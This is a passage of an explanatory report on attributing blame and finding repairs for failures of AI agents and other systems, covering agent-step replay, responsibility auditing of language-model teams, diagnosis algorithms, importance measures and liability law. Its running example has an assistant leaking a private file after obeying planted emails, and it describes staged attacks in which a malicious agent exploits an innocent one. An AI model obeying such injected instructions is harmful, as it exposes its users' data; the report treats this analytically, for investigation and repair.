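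We also can't tell why repair failed in the other 57 per cent of runs. The model may not have thought of the right correction, or the agent may have lacked information it needed. But an overdetermined failure would look the same, because every step would score 0, just as all five conditions of the leaked file would.

In a joint failure, a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Correcting either step saves the run, so both score 1. These scores correctly identify the two causes, but reading them as shares of responsibility counts the same failure twice.

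Running the agent forward from a corrected step can change the later steps too, so a step's score can depend on luck. Suppose steps 2 and 6 each contain a mistake that would ruin the answer by itself. If we correct step 2 and the agent happens not to repeat its mistake at step 6, the run succeeds and step 2 gets all the credit. If the agent makes the mistake at step 6 again, the run fails and step 2 scores 0.

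Shah's Causal Agent Replay accounts for luck by running the agent many times. Each time, the same agent decides again at a given step and continues from there, rather than being given a correct action. The step's effect is how much the rate of bad outcomes falls.

Shah tested this on an artificial run whose causes were known. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. From the total that Shah gives, each of the two steps must go wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent decides again. The effects are then easy to calculate:

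- Deciding again at the first step also means deciding again at the second. The chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91.
- Deciding again at the second step leaves the first mistake in place. The chance falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70.

The two effects add up to 1.61, although redoing the whole run would lower the chance of failure by only 0.91. The first step also looks more important merely because it came first. An irrelevant first step would also have an effect of 0.91, since redoing it means redoing everything after it.

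This is why Shah looks for the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero. In the artificial run, that step is the second of the two mistakes, but it would be the first under the earliest-step convention. Neither choice shows that both mistakes were necessary for the run to fail.

For such cases Shah also estimates Shapley values, treating each step as a player that can either keep its original decision or decide again. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The exact values add up to 0.91 rather than 1 because the run would have failed 9 per cent of the time even if every step had decided again.

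### Failures with planted causes

Shah's artificial run has only three steps. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) reports a larger test, which simulated agents handling payment problems for a shop. In a typical case, a customer's payment goes through but the confirmation message gets lost. The agent checks, sees no payment and closes the case. The customer never receives the goods they paid for, and the shop loses money.

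The simulation can replay any case with one message restored or one decision changed and everything else the same. Sharma planted faults in cases that the agents had handled correctly, so the causes of the resulting losses were known. Each case also contained harmless faults as distractors. There were 545 cases of four kinds, and the table gives the percentage in which each of three methods ranked a true cause first.

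| What caused the loss | Cases | Changing only the agent's steps | Repairing one message at a time | Finding the smallest joint repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty message | 169 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faulty messages, harmful only together | 126 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two faulty messages, each harmful by itself | 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The agent's own decisions | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

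Repairing one message at a time worked for joint failures but failed completely for overdetermined ones, as expected from the argument about single changes. The last method searches for the smallest group of messages whose joint repair removes the loss. Sharma calls this group a "minimal sufficient set", meaning sufficient to fix the problem, and this report calls it a minimal repair set. Single repairs recovered 82.4 per cent of the money lost to faulty messages, and joint repairs recovered all of it.

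Joint repair also needed few replays, 2.3 per case on average, because no case needed more than two repairs. Shapley values also ranked a true cause first in every kind of case, but took about 280 replays. They give each message's share of the loss, but someone who only wants to know what to fix may not need that.

The method that changes only the agent's steps was bound to score these zeros because its model has no variables for messages. It can't identify a message as a cause, so it always attributes the failure to an agent's decision. It assigned the agents $114,383 of losses that faulty messages had caused. Halpern describes this dependence on the choice of variables, which here favours whoever runs the message system. Sharma points out that several published methods, including CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, also change only the agent's steps, although the experiment didn't test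 them.

In one case, the shop lost $28 after a confirmation went missing and another message arrived out of order. Repairing either message would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigns $14 to each. The method limited to the agent's steps reports that the agent should have shipped the goods at the start. That would have avoided the loss, but the agent had no evidence yet that the customer had paid.

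Sharma also splits each loss into three parts:

total loss = (agent's loss with the faults − agent's loss without them) + (agent's loss without the faults − best agent's loss without them) + best agent's loss without the faults.

The first part measures the effect of the faulty messages, the second the effect of the agent's own decisions, and the third is what even the best available agent would have lost. For one agent, which lost $134 per case on average, the parts were 59, 17 and 23 per cent. The parts can also be negative. An agent that shipped goods at the first sign of payment lost slightly less with the faults, apparently because a missing message sometimes stopped it from acting too soon.

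The parts always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on which change comes first. Sharma repairs the messages first and then replaces the agent. The best agent lost about $31 per case on average whether or not there were faults, so replacing the agent first would remove all of the avoidable loss, and repairing the messages afterwards would remove none. The faults cost money only when the agent handled them badly, so the faults and the agent jointly caused much of the loss. Sharma's order attributes all of this joint loss to the messages, but one could also choose to attribute it to the agent.

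All of the agents were fixed programs, not language models, which made exact replay possible. A language-model agent might respond differently each time, and Sharma leaves open whether the results would carry over. Overdetermination was also uncommon when Sharma did not deliberately introduce it. In 5.6 per cent of ordinary cases with losses from faulty messages, no single repair helped at all. Interactions of some kind were more common. In 27.8 per cent of these cases, the effects of the single repairs didn't add up to the effect of repairing everything.

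### Grading every cause and checking duties

Du and Chen's auditing system, Audita, gives each agent a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit. It first discards preempted causes, which are commands whose effect never reached the outcome, such as an order to move a robot that a supervisor halted in time. It then searches the remaining commands for causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and gives each agent the highest degree of responsibility found among its messages. A message that an agent should have sent but didn't also counts as a possible cause. Before reporting a cause, Audita re-runs the incident without it to confirm that this would have prevented the harm or made it less likely.

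Audita separately tests whether each agent breached a duty. The operator has to register the duties, and an auditor must be able to check each one from the agent's messages and the inputs it received. For example, an agent that solves a problem must give the answer that its own working leads to. Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and had a degree above 0.

Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers and a verifier. Some of the faults were deliberate. Du and Chen expected very few joint failures, but almost all the failures were joint. A solver made a mistake, the aggregator let it through, and the team would have succeeded if either had done its job.

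They report that 95 to 98 per cent of failures were joint across three sets of problems. Their own counts are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41, or 98, 91 and 95 per cent, so the range should start at 91. The finding also depends heavily on the design of the team. If an aggregator has a duty that would have stopped a wrong answer, its failure to perform that duty is almost by definition a but-for cause of the wrong answer. Still, many real systems include an agent whose job is to catch mistakes, and a method that identifies only one responsible agent will leave out either that agent or the one that made the mistake.

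Who&When may have the same gap. In 58.7 per cent of its logs, Du and Chen found an agent that had a supervising or checking role, did not mention the decisive error, and was not labelled as the culprit. But they identified these agents by their role names, and did not show that pointing out the error would have prevented the failure.

The next table gives each method's average error on the mathematics teams, measured as the distance between its degrees of responsibility and the true ones.

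| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the duty test | 0.408 |
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |

Audita did slightly better without the right answers because a solver can follow all its duties, reason consistently and still be wrong. The version given the right answers counted such honest errors as breaches, but under Du and Chen's standard an agent that breached no duty is not culpable.

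The "true" degrees in this comparison are Chockler–Halpern degrees restricted to agents that breached a duty, which is also what Audita computes. The Shapley value measures something else and ignores duties, so its larger error does not show that it is a worse measure of causal contribution. Without the duty test, Audita had a larger error than the Shapley value, so its lead comes from applying the same duties that define the "true" degrees. Even with the duty test, Audita's error on Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of three models, was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

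The comparison with the language-model judge is more informative, because a judge that names one culprit can't describe a joint failure under any definition. But Audita's advantage depends on re-running the system. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version of Audita to the fixed logs of Who&When, it identified the right agent in 41 per cent of cases and the right step in 32 per cent. The best results for a judge using the same model were 51 and 34 per cent.

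They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated accidents in a robot-operated facility. It includes overdetermined, preempted and joint failures as well as omissions. Audita made no errors on the five main kinds of accident. A separate program computed the right answers from the same definitions Audita uses, so this result shows that Audita works as designed, not that the definitions are right. When an accident was nobody's fault, Audita never named a culprit, but the language-model judges always did, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

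Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents, and none of them describes an overdetermined accident. When several things had gone wrong, each one was necessary for the accident. Together with Sharma's 5.6 per cent, this suggests that joint causes are much more common in practice than cases like the leaked file. This evidence is weak because Sharma's figure comes from a simulation, and investigators who have found one sufficient cause may not look for another.

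The duty test also helps when a malicious agent makes an innocent one a cause of harm. Suppose an attacker's agent sends a harmful command only if it first receives a routine message from its victim. The harm would not have happened without that message, so the message is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Du and Chen staged 600 attacks of this and a related kind, and the victim's degree rose to 1 in all of them. Audita never classified the victim as culpable, because the victim had breached no duty.

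But the verdict then depends heavily on which duties the operator registers. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always come with the standard used to reach it.

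## How are the possible repairs found, and which should come first?

After deciding who breached a duty, the company still needs to know which combinations of changes would have prevented the failure, so that it can stop it from happening again. The leaked-file example has only two minimal repair sets, {L, A} and {L, E1, E2, E3}, but a system with dozens of faults can have thousands. Algorithms can find these sets, but they can become very slow as the number of faults grows. The company then has to choose among the repairs, and the smallest may not be the cheapest or the most durable.

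### From sufficient sets to repair sets

The standard method comes from fault diagnosis. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components that could account for a machine's behaviour if they were faulty and everything else worked. For the leak, the diagnoses are the minimal repair sets, which are the minimal hitting sets of {L}, {A, E1}, {A, E2} and {A, E3}.

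Reiter's algorithm finds the possible repairs by building a tree of choices. At each point, we look for a sufficient set that contains none of our choices so far, and start a separate branch for each of its members. A branch ends when its choices include a member of every sufficient set, or when they include a repair set we have already found.

| Chosen so far | A sufficient set this misses | Next step |
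|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {L} | Choose L |
| L | {A, E1} | Branch to A and to E1 |
| L, A | None | Record the repair set {L, A} |
| L, E1 | {A, E2} | Branch to A and to E2 |
| L, E1, A | None | Stop, because this includes {L, A} |
| L, E1, E2 | {A, E3} | Branch to A and to E3 |
| L, E1, E2, A | None | Stop, because this includes {L, A} |
| L, E1, E2, E3 | None | Record the repair set {L, E1, E2, E3} |

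The order matters because working through the shorter branches first means we have already found {L, A} by the time we reach {L, E1, A}. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016), a survey of twenty such algorithms, reports that Reiter's original algorithm could still miss some repair sets. Russell Greiner and colleagues corrected Reiter's version in 1989.

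An investigator rarely starts with a full list of sufficient sets. *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2017) describes a method that doesn't need one. The method proposes a minimal repair for the sufficient sets found so far and tests whether that repair would have prevented the failure. If not, the conditions the repair leaves unchanged must include another sufficient set, which the method adds to the list.

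Suppose the investigator of the leak knows only about the public link and first proposes closing it. A test shows that the file still gets out, and the investigator finds {A, E1} among the remaining conditions. The next proposal might be {L, A}, which works. The investigator has found a repair after identifying only two of the four sufficient sets. For an AI agent, each test could be a re-run of the failed task. In the worst case, though, the method requires finding exponentially many sufficient sets between one repair and the next.

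### Diagnoses and degrees of responsibility

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects Reiter's theory to the Chockler–Halpern degree. A component is a cause of the misbehaviour exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. The other components in that diagnosis are the ones that must also be changed before the outcome depends on it. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it. This result applies to models that specify how each component behaves when it works but not when it is faulty.

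This is the rule that gave L and A a degree of 1/2 and each email 1/4, now applied to machines. But a degree means something different when nobody knows which components are broken. Reiter's main example is a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits and gets both digits of the answer wrong. It has three diagnoses, {X1}, {X2, O1} and {X2, A2}, where each letter-number pair names a gate. Bertossi's rule gives X1 a degree of 1, and X2, O1 and A2 a degree of 1/2 each.

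Yet X1 may be working, because the three diagnoses are alternative guesses about which gates have failed. Reiter recommends taking further measurements, such as probing the circuit, to decide between them. Measurements could not decide between the two repair sets for the leak in this way, because the investigator already knows that all five conditions held, and either repair would have worked.

### Ten pairs of causes, 1,024 repairs

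Suppose a company runs ten assistants, each with its own weakness, and each has received an email that exploits it. Any one of them could leak the file, so there are ten minimal sufficient sets, each consisting of a weakness and its email. A minimal repair removes one member of each pair. With two choices for each pair, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal repairs. In general, n separate pairs give n minimal sufficient sets and 2ⁿ minimal repairs, so thirty pairs give more than a billion repairs.

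Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona use such pairs to show that no algorithm can always list every minimal hitting set quickly, because the list itself can be too long. They add that, as of 2016, nobody knew whether an algorithm could list them all in time polynomial in the combined length of the input and the list.

This failure is easy to repair because any choice of one member from each pair will do, and all 1,024 possible repairs have ten members. Small repairs are harder to find when the sufficient sets overlap irregularly, so that removing one condition might break many sets or just one. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that deciding whether a hitting set of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed repair works and is within the size limit, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

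An investigator who wants only small repairs can save a lot of work by limiting the depth of the tree. With a limit of three changes, the search for the leaked file would find {L, A} but miss the set with all three emails, even if deleting the emails were the better repair.

### How hard is it to identify a cause?

Given a list of minimal sufficient sets for a case like the leak, the causes are easy to identify, because every condition in those sets is a cause. Calculating a condition's Chockler–Halpern degree is harder, because it requires finding the smallest repair set that contains the condition, which is at least as hard as Karp's problem.

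In general, an investigator has only the equations of a structural model. How hard it is to decide whether something is a cause then depends on which version of the Halpern–Pearl definition they use. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues report how hard it is under the original and updated versions.

| Version | Complexity class | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original, yes-or-no variables only | NP-complete | Finding changes that make the outcome depend on the cause |
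| Original, any variables | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Finding those changes, when even checking a proposal may require a long search |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | The same, plus proving that no smaller part of the cause would do |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete | Finding a change that removes the outcome, and proving that no smaller part of the cause would do |

The updated version is harder than the original because the outcome must persist even when the tester makes only some of the changes, and there can be a huge number of partial combinations to check. The modified version avoids this problem because the tester can never change the other variables.

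Computing a degree of responsibility takes only a few more questions of the same kind. A computer can check whether the degree is at least some middle value, discard half the possibilities and repeat, so about ten questions are enough for 1,000 possible degrees. Computing the degree of blame requires a degree of responsibility for every situation the agent considered possible, but the computer can work on all of them at once.

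These worst-case results imply that no method is likely to be fast on every model, but a particular model may still be easy.

### An algorithm that finds every cause

Until recently, exact algorithms for the modified definition stopped after finding one smallest cause, which is not enough for comparing repairs. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm called TrAC and proves that it returns every cause of an outcome and nothing else. TrAC requires a complete structural model without loops and the background facts of the case.

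TrAC works backwards from the outcome that did not happen. For the leak, that outcome is "the file stays private", and TrAC uses the equations to find which combinations of values would produce it. It then generates sets of variables to test by starting from the outcome and either replacing each variable with its direct causes or keeping it, until it has traced every route back. It divides each set in every possible way into variables to change and variables to hold at their actual values. Finally, it discards any cause that contains a smaller one.

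In the richer model of the two rocks, TrAC returns "Suzy throws" and "Suzy hits" as causes of the broken bottle. For the leaked file, a correct algorithm has to return the two minimal repair sets.

The search still grows exponentially with the number of variables upstream of the outcome. Each can be changed, held fixed or left alone, so a model with 14 of them has up to 3¹⁴ combinations, or about 4.8 million. TrAC tests small sets first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. In the denser models with at least ten variables, its shortcuts removed more than 97 per cent of the candidate sets on average.

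Woydt and colleagues ran the method on 390 random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables, and it finished on all of them. With 16 variables, it ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes. Each extra variable doubles the memory needed, so a larger computer would not help much. Methods that find only one cause were faster, as expected, because that task is easier.

The leaked file example needs only six variables, including the leak itself. The log of a failed AI agent might have a hundred steps, and an investigator would have to reduce it to about a dozen variables before using TrAC. The guarantee then applies to the reduced model, so if the investigator leaves out the variable for a missing safeguard, the algorithm cannot find that safeguard.

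### Failures that only a simulator can replay

When a car driven by a large neural network crashes, investigators can change the scene in a simulator and see whether the car crashes again, even though nobody can write out useful equations for how the network drives. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) did this for 32 crashes on a track with 6 to 15 obstacles in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. ("Cyber-physical" systems are machines controlled by software.) For each crash, they looked for a smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it on an otherwise empty track.

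With 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A faster method first removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, then adds the obstacles back in order of degree until the crash recurs. Finally, it looks for a smaller set among the obstacles it added back. With 200 random trials, the whole process took a median of 399 runs and found sets just as small. With 100 trials, it took 1,261 runs, more than the exhaustive search, because poor estimates led to a much longer search.

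The degree of responsibility is a rough guide here because it counts only how many obstacles have to go. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), obstacles can also move, and a small move counts for less than a large one. The new measure is

distance-weighted responsibility = 1 / (1 + d),

where d is the distance between the original scene and the nearest changed scene that gives a different outcome, counting only changes that involve the obstacle in question and move no obstacle unnecessarily.

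In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles changes the outcome, so all five have an ordinary degree of responsibility of 1. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9, the three that are enough to reproduce the crash, have the highest distance-weighted scores, at 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66. Obstacles 0 and 5 score 0.36 and 0.38. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and 0.36 to a distance of about 1.78.

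Yaacov and colleagues tested the measure on 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles. They checked how early each ranking included all the obstacles in a minimal sufficient set. The distance-weighted ranking did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the other. They also describe the ordinary degree as the special case in which distance is the number of variables changed. That is slightly wrong, because the count has to leave out the cause itself, or a but-for cause would score 1/2.

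The same crash shows that deriving repairs from sufficient sets can miss some. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 form its only minimal sufficient set, so Reiter's method would find only repairs that remove at least one of them. Every repair would have to do so if adding an obstacle could never prevent a crash. But removing obstacle 0 also changes the outcome, presumably because the car then takes a different route. In cases like this, an investigator has to search for repairs directly.

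A change can also alter the outcome without repairing the failure. Both driving papers treat a collision with a different obstacle as a different outcome. This makes sense for explaining a particular crash, but a change that only makes the car hit a different obstacle is no use as a repair. A carmaker also can't remove obstacles from the roads, so it would have to fix the network that steers the car, and these models have no variable for that network.

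### The smallest repair and the cheapest

For the leaked file, the smallest repair is to close the link and retrain the assistant, since {L, A} has two members and {L, E1, E2, E3} has four. Suppose closing the link costs 1, deleting each email costs 1 and retraining the assistant costs 10. The smallest repair then costs 11, while closing the link and deleting the three emails costs 4.

A small change to Reiter's tree search finds the cheapest repairs first. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) gives each branch a probability and extends the most probable branch first, so it finds the most probable diagnoses first. If we use costs instead of probabilities and always extend the cheapest branch, the search reaches {L, E1, E2, E3} before {L, A}.

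However, deleting three emails prevents only the leak they would cause. If three new ones arrive each week, the company has to pay 3 every week to delete them.

| Total cost after | Close the link and delete emails | Close the link and retrain the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 | 11 |
| 2 weeks | 7 | 11 |
| 3 weeks | 10 | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 11 |

Retraining is cheaper from the fourth week. If only one email arrived each week, it would not become cheaper until the eleventh.

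The table also assumes that staff delete every email before the assistant reads it. If they have a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, they have a 73 per cent chance of catching all three in a week. Over four weeks, the chance that at least one gets through is 72 per cent. Retraining might also fail, so the company would need to test the retrained assistant on planted emails before relying on it.

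The company can combine these repairs. It could close the link and delete the emails on the first day, then keep deleting new ones until the retrained assistant was ready. Whichever repair it chooses, it has to make every change that repair requires. Closing the link alone would not have prevented the leak, just as some losses in Sharma's simulated shop disappeared only when two messages were repaired together. Who should pay is a separate question. Some legal theorists would place the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

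### Fault-tree importance measures

Reliability engineers usually want to know how often a system will fail in future, so their measures include the probability of each fault. The statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed the best-known one in 1969:

Birnbaum importance of i = P(failure if i is present) − P(failure if i is absent).

It measures how much difference a fault makes to the chance of failure. The Fussell–Vesely importance, another common measure, looks at the minimal sufficient sets:

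Fussell–Vesely importance of i = P(at least one minimal sufficient set containing i is complete, given that the system fails).

If every condition in the leaked-file example has a probability of 1/2, the Birnbaum importance equals the causal effect that database researchers calculate with coin tosses. Engineers would replace the coin tosses with estimates of how common each fault is.

Suppose that each week there is a 0.1 chance that somebody leaves the link public and a 0.9 chance that the assistant would obey a planted email, and that each of three attackers has a 0.5 chance of sending one. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak that week is 0.81.

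| Condition | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Chance of a leak after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: the link is public | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| A: the assistant obeys emails | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Each planted email | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

With these probabilities, the assistant's weakness matters far more than the link by either measure. A public link would guarantee a leak, but the link is rarely public, and in most weeks the file would leak anyway.

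The measures give different results for the emails. Each attacker's email is involved in more than half of leaks, so its Fussell–Vesely importance is high. But another attacker has often sent one too, so one email makes little difference, and its Birnbaum importance is about the same as the link's.

The last column is the most useful for deciding what to repair first. Retraining the assistant lowers the weekly chance of a leak by 0.71 for a cost of 10, or about 0.07 per unit of cost. Permanently closing the link lowers it by only 0.02 for a cost of 1. But once the assistant is safe, closing the link removes the remaining 0.10 for the same cost, which is a larger reduction per unit than retraining gave. Engineers therefore need to recalculate the benefits after each repair.

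These probabilities are invented, and a company might struggle to estimate real ones for a new kind of AI failure. The events are also probably not independent, since attackers who hear that an assistant is vulnerable will send more emails. Importance measures describe future weeks, not the incident under investigation. The link was public on the day of the leak, even if that is rare, so its low importance does not reduce the administrator's contribution to that leak.

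### Do people already name the best thing to change?

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that ordinary talk about causes helps people find something suitable to change. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. Each wire is a but-for cause of the short circuit, with a degree of responsibility of 1, but people say that the red wire caused it. This is useful because moving the red wire fixes the machine, whereas moving the black one would stop it from working as designed.

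A broken rule seems to affect people's causal judgments even when there is no harm to blame anyone for. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this with a story in which a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist follows the rules, but the doctor signs despite a policy against using the drug for this condition. The patient recovers. Participants were more willing to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did.

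*Causal judgments approximate the effectiveness of future interventions* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) makes the link to repair more precise. It argues that people rate a factor as more of a cause when intervening on it in future would make more difference. This measure closely resembles Birnbaum importance, and it explains why people rate a six as more of a cause than heads when a player needs both to win. Changing the die roll matters only when the coin lands heads, so the six has an importance of 1/2. Changing the coin toss matters only when the die shows a six, so heads has an importance of 1/6.

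If either result is enough to win, the order reverses, as it does in people's judgments. The six matters only when the coin lands tails, so its importance is 1/2. Heads matters whenever the die doesn't show a six, so its importance is 5/6.

Whether something is worth changing also depends on who is receiving the explanation. In *Do as I explain* (2024), Kirfel, Harding and colleagues varied what a listener wanted to achieve and which actions the listener could take. Across twelve conditions, people tended to choose explanations that pointed the listener to the best available action.

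This research explains how people select causes, but the causes they select can be poor guides to repair. In the leaked-file example, the planted emails may seem the obvious cause because the attackers broke the most serious norm. But the company cannot stop strangers from sending emails, and new ones would work just as well. A speaker who considered what each listener could fix would tell the administrator about the link and the developer about the assistant. The company would need both repairs to keep the file private.

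## Which party should answer for the failure?

Closing the link and retraining the assistant would prevent the next leak, but somebody also has to pay for the damage from this one. Suppose the file belonged to a client of the company, and the client lost $1 million because outsiders read it. Lawyers call this an indivisible harm because nobody can say which part of the loss came from which route. The client could sue the company, which as an employer is liable for its administrator's carelessness at work, the assistant's developer and, if anyone can find them, the attackers.

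A party can be a cause of the leak without being liable for it. Like Audita, courts treat duty, breach and causation as separate questions. Porter and colleagues distinguish a duty of care, which requires what a reasonable person in the same role would do, from an absolute duty, which a party has to meet whatever the effort or cost. If the company, the developer and the attackers all breached some duty to the client, a court still has to decide whether each breach caused the loss, and who pays how much.

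### Several sufficient causes in US law

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts volume on physical and emotional harm covers overdetermination, where each of several acts would have caused the harm on its own at the same time. Under this section, each act counts as a cause.

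Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, quote the official illustration. Two campers, Rosaria and Vincenzo, each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed, so both campers are causes. The Principles of European Tort Law, a similar but non-binding summary by European scholars, contain the same rule.

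The Restatement's comments extend the rule to sets of acts. In another illustration, three people lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain, though any two of them would have been enough. Each is a cause, as under the NESS test. The comments add that this remains true even if somebody else's conduct was sufficient alone. By this reasoning, the developer can't escape liability by pointing out that the public link would have leaked the file anyway. (The client might still need a contract or a statute to sue on, since US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.)

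In Halpern's pollution example, one company dumped enough to kill the fish by itself, while the other dumped a smaller amount that was enough only when combined with part of the first company's. The Restatement leaves future courts to decide whether the smaller polluter in such a case is a cause.

### Who pays the victim?

Suppose a jury assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility for the leak to the attackers, 25 per cent to the developer and 15 per cent to the company, and the police never find the attackers. How much the client recovers then depends on which of two rules applies.

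Under **joint and several liability**, the client can collect the whole $1 million from either the developer or the company. Whichever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. If they split the attackers' portion in proportion to their own percentages, the developer pays $625,000 and the company $375,000.

Under **several liability**, each party owes only its own percentage. The client collects $250,000 from the developer and $150,000 from the company, and bears the other $600,000.

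US states differ on which rule they use, and many use a mixture. Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, anyone who is liable for failing to protect the victim from a specific deliberate wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's percentage. If the developer's duty was to guard against planted instructions, the client could collect up to $850,000 from the developer, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

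The same volume lists two factors a jury should consider when it sets the percentages: the nature of each party's conduct, including what the party knew and intended, and the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. The percentages therefore mix fault with causation, and there is no formula for combining them.

### When nobody knows who caused the harm

These rules assume that the victim can prove who caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. Otherwise, both careless hunters would have escaped liability because the victim could not prove which one had shot him.

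In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard a case with about 200 possible culprits. The plaintiff blamed her tumour on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she couldn't identify the manufacturer. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe a part of her loss equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove it had not made the dose her mother took.

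| Rule | Must the victim prove that this defendant was a cause? | What the defendant owes the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Yes | The whole loss |
| Several liability | Yes | A percentage based on fault and the strength of the causal connection |
| *Summers v. Tice* | No, if all the defendants were careless and one of them was the cause | The whole loss |
| *Sindell* | No, if the defendant sold the same drug | A percentage equal to its market share |

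None of these amounts is a degree of causation. Market share is used to estimate the probability that a company made the dose, and only the manufacturer that made it caused the injury. In his introduction to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), the economist Bruno Deffains notes that charging two possible culprits half each always overcharges one and undercharges the other. Using market shares reduces such errors, but Deffains doubts that it gives companies the best incentive to prevent harm.

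The *Summers* rule would be useful for the leaked file only if a single route had delivered it and the logs had been lost. In the original example, the client can prove that both routes delivered it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A recent case about a driver-assistance system shows how much the percentages can matter. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

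In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, intended to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's 67 per cent.

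The jury can't have got these percentages from the causal structure alone. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a defective car, each was a but-for cause with a Chockler–Halpern degree of 1, and the Shapley value would give each half. The jury presumably thought McGee had behaved worse, or that his conduct was more closely connected to the crash.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That cap would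 be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

### Paying in proportion to causal contribution

Some theorists would replace the jury's judgment with a principle. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. When several causes produce a harm together, the contribution of cause i is

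P(harm | i and the background conditions) / Σⱼ P(harm | j and the background conditions),

where the sum runs over all the causes in the group.

The correction to *Partial Liability* (2017) gives the figures for a drunk driver who crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, and the rain about 18 per cent. On Kaiserman's principle, the driver owes about 82 per cent of the victim's loss.

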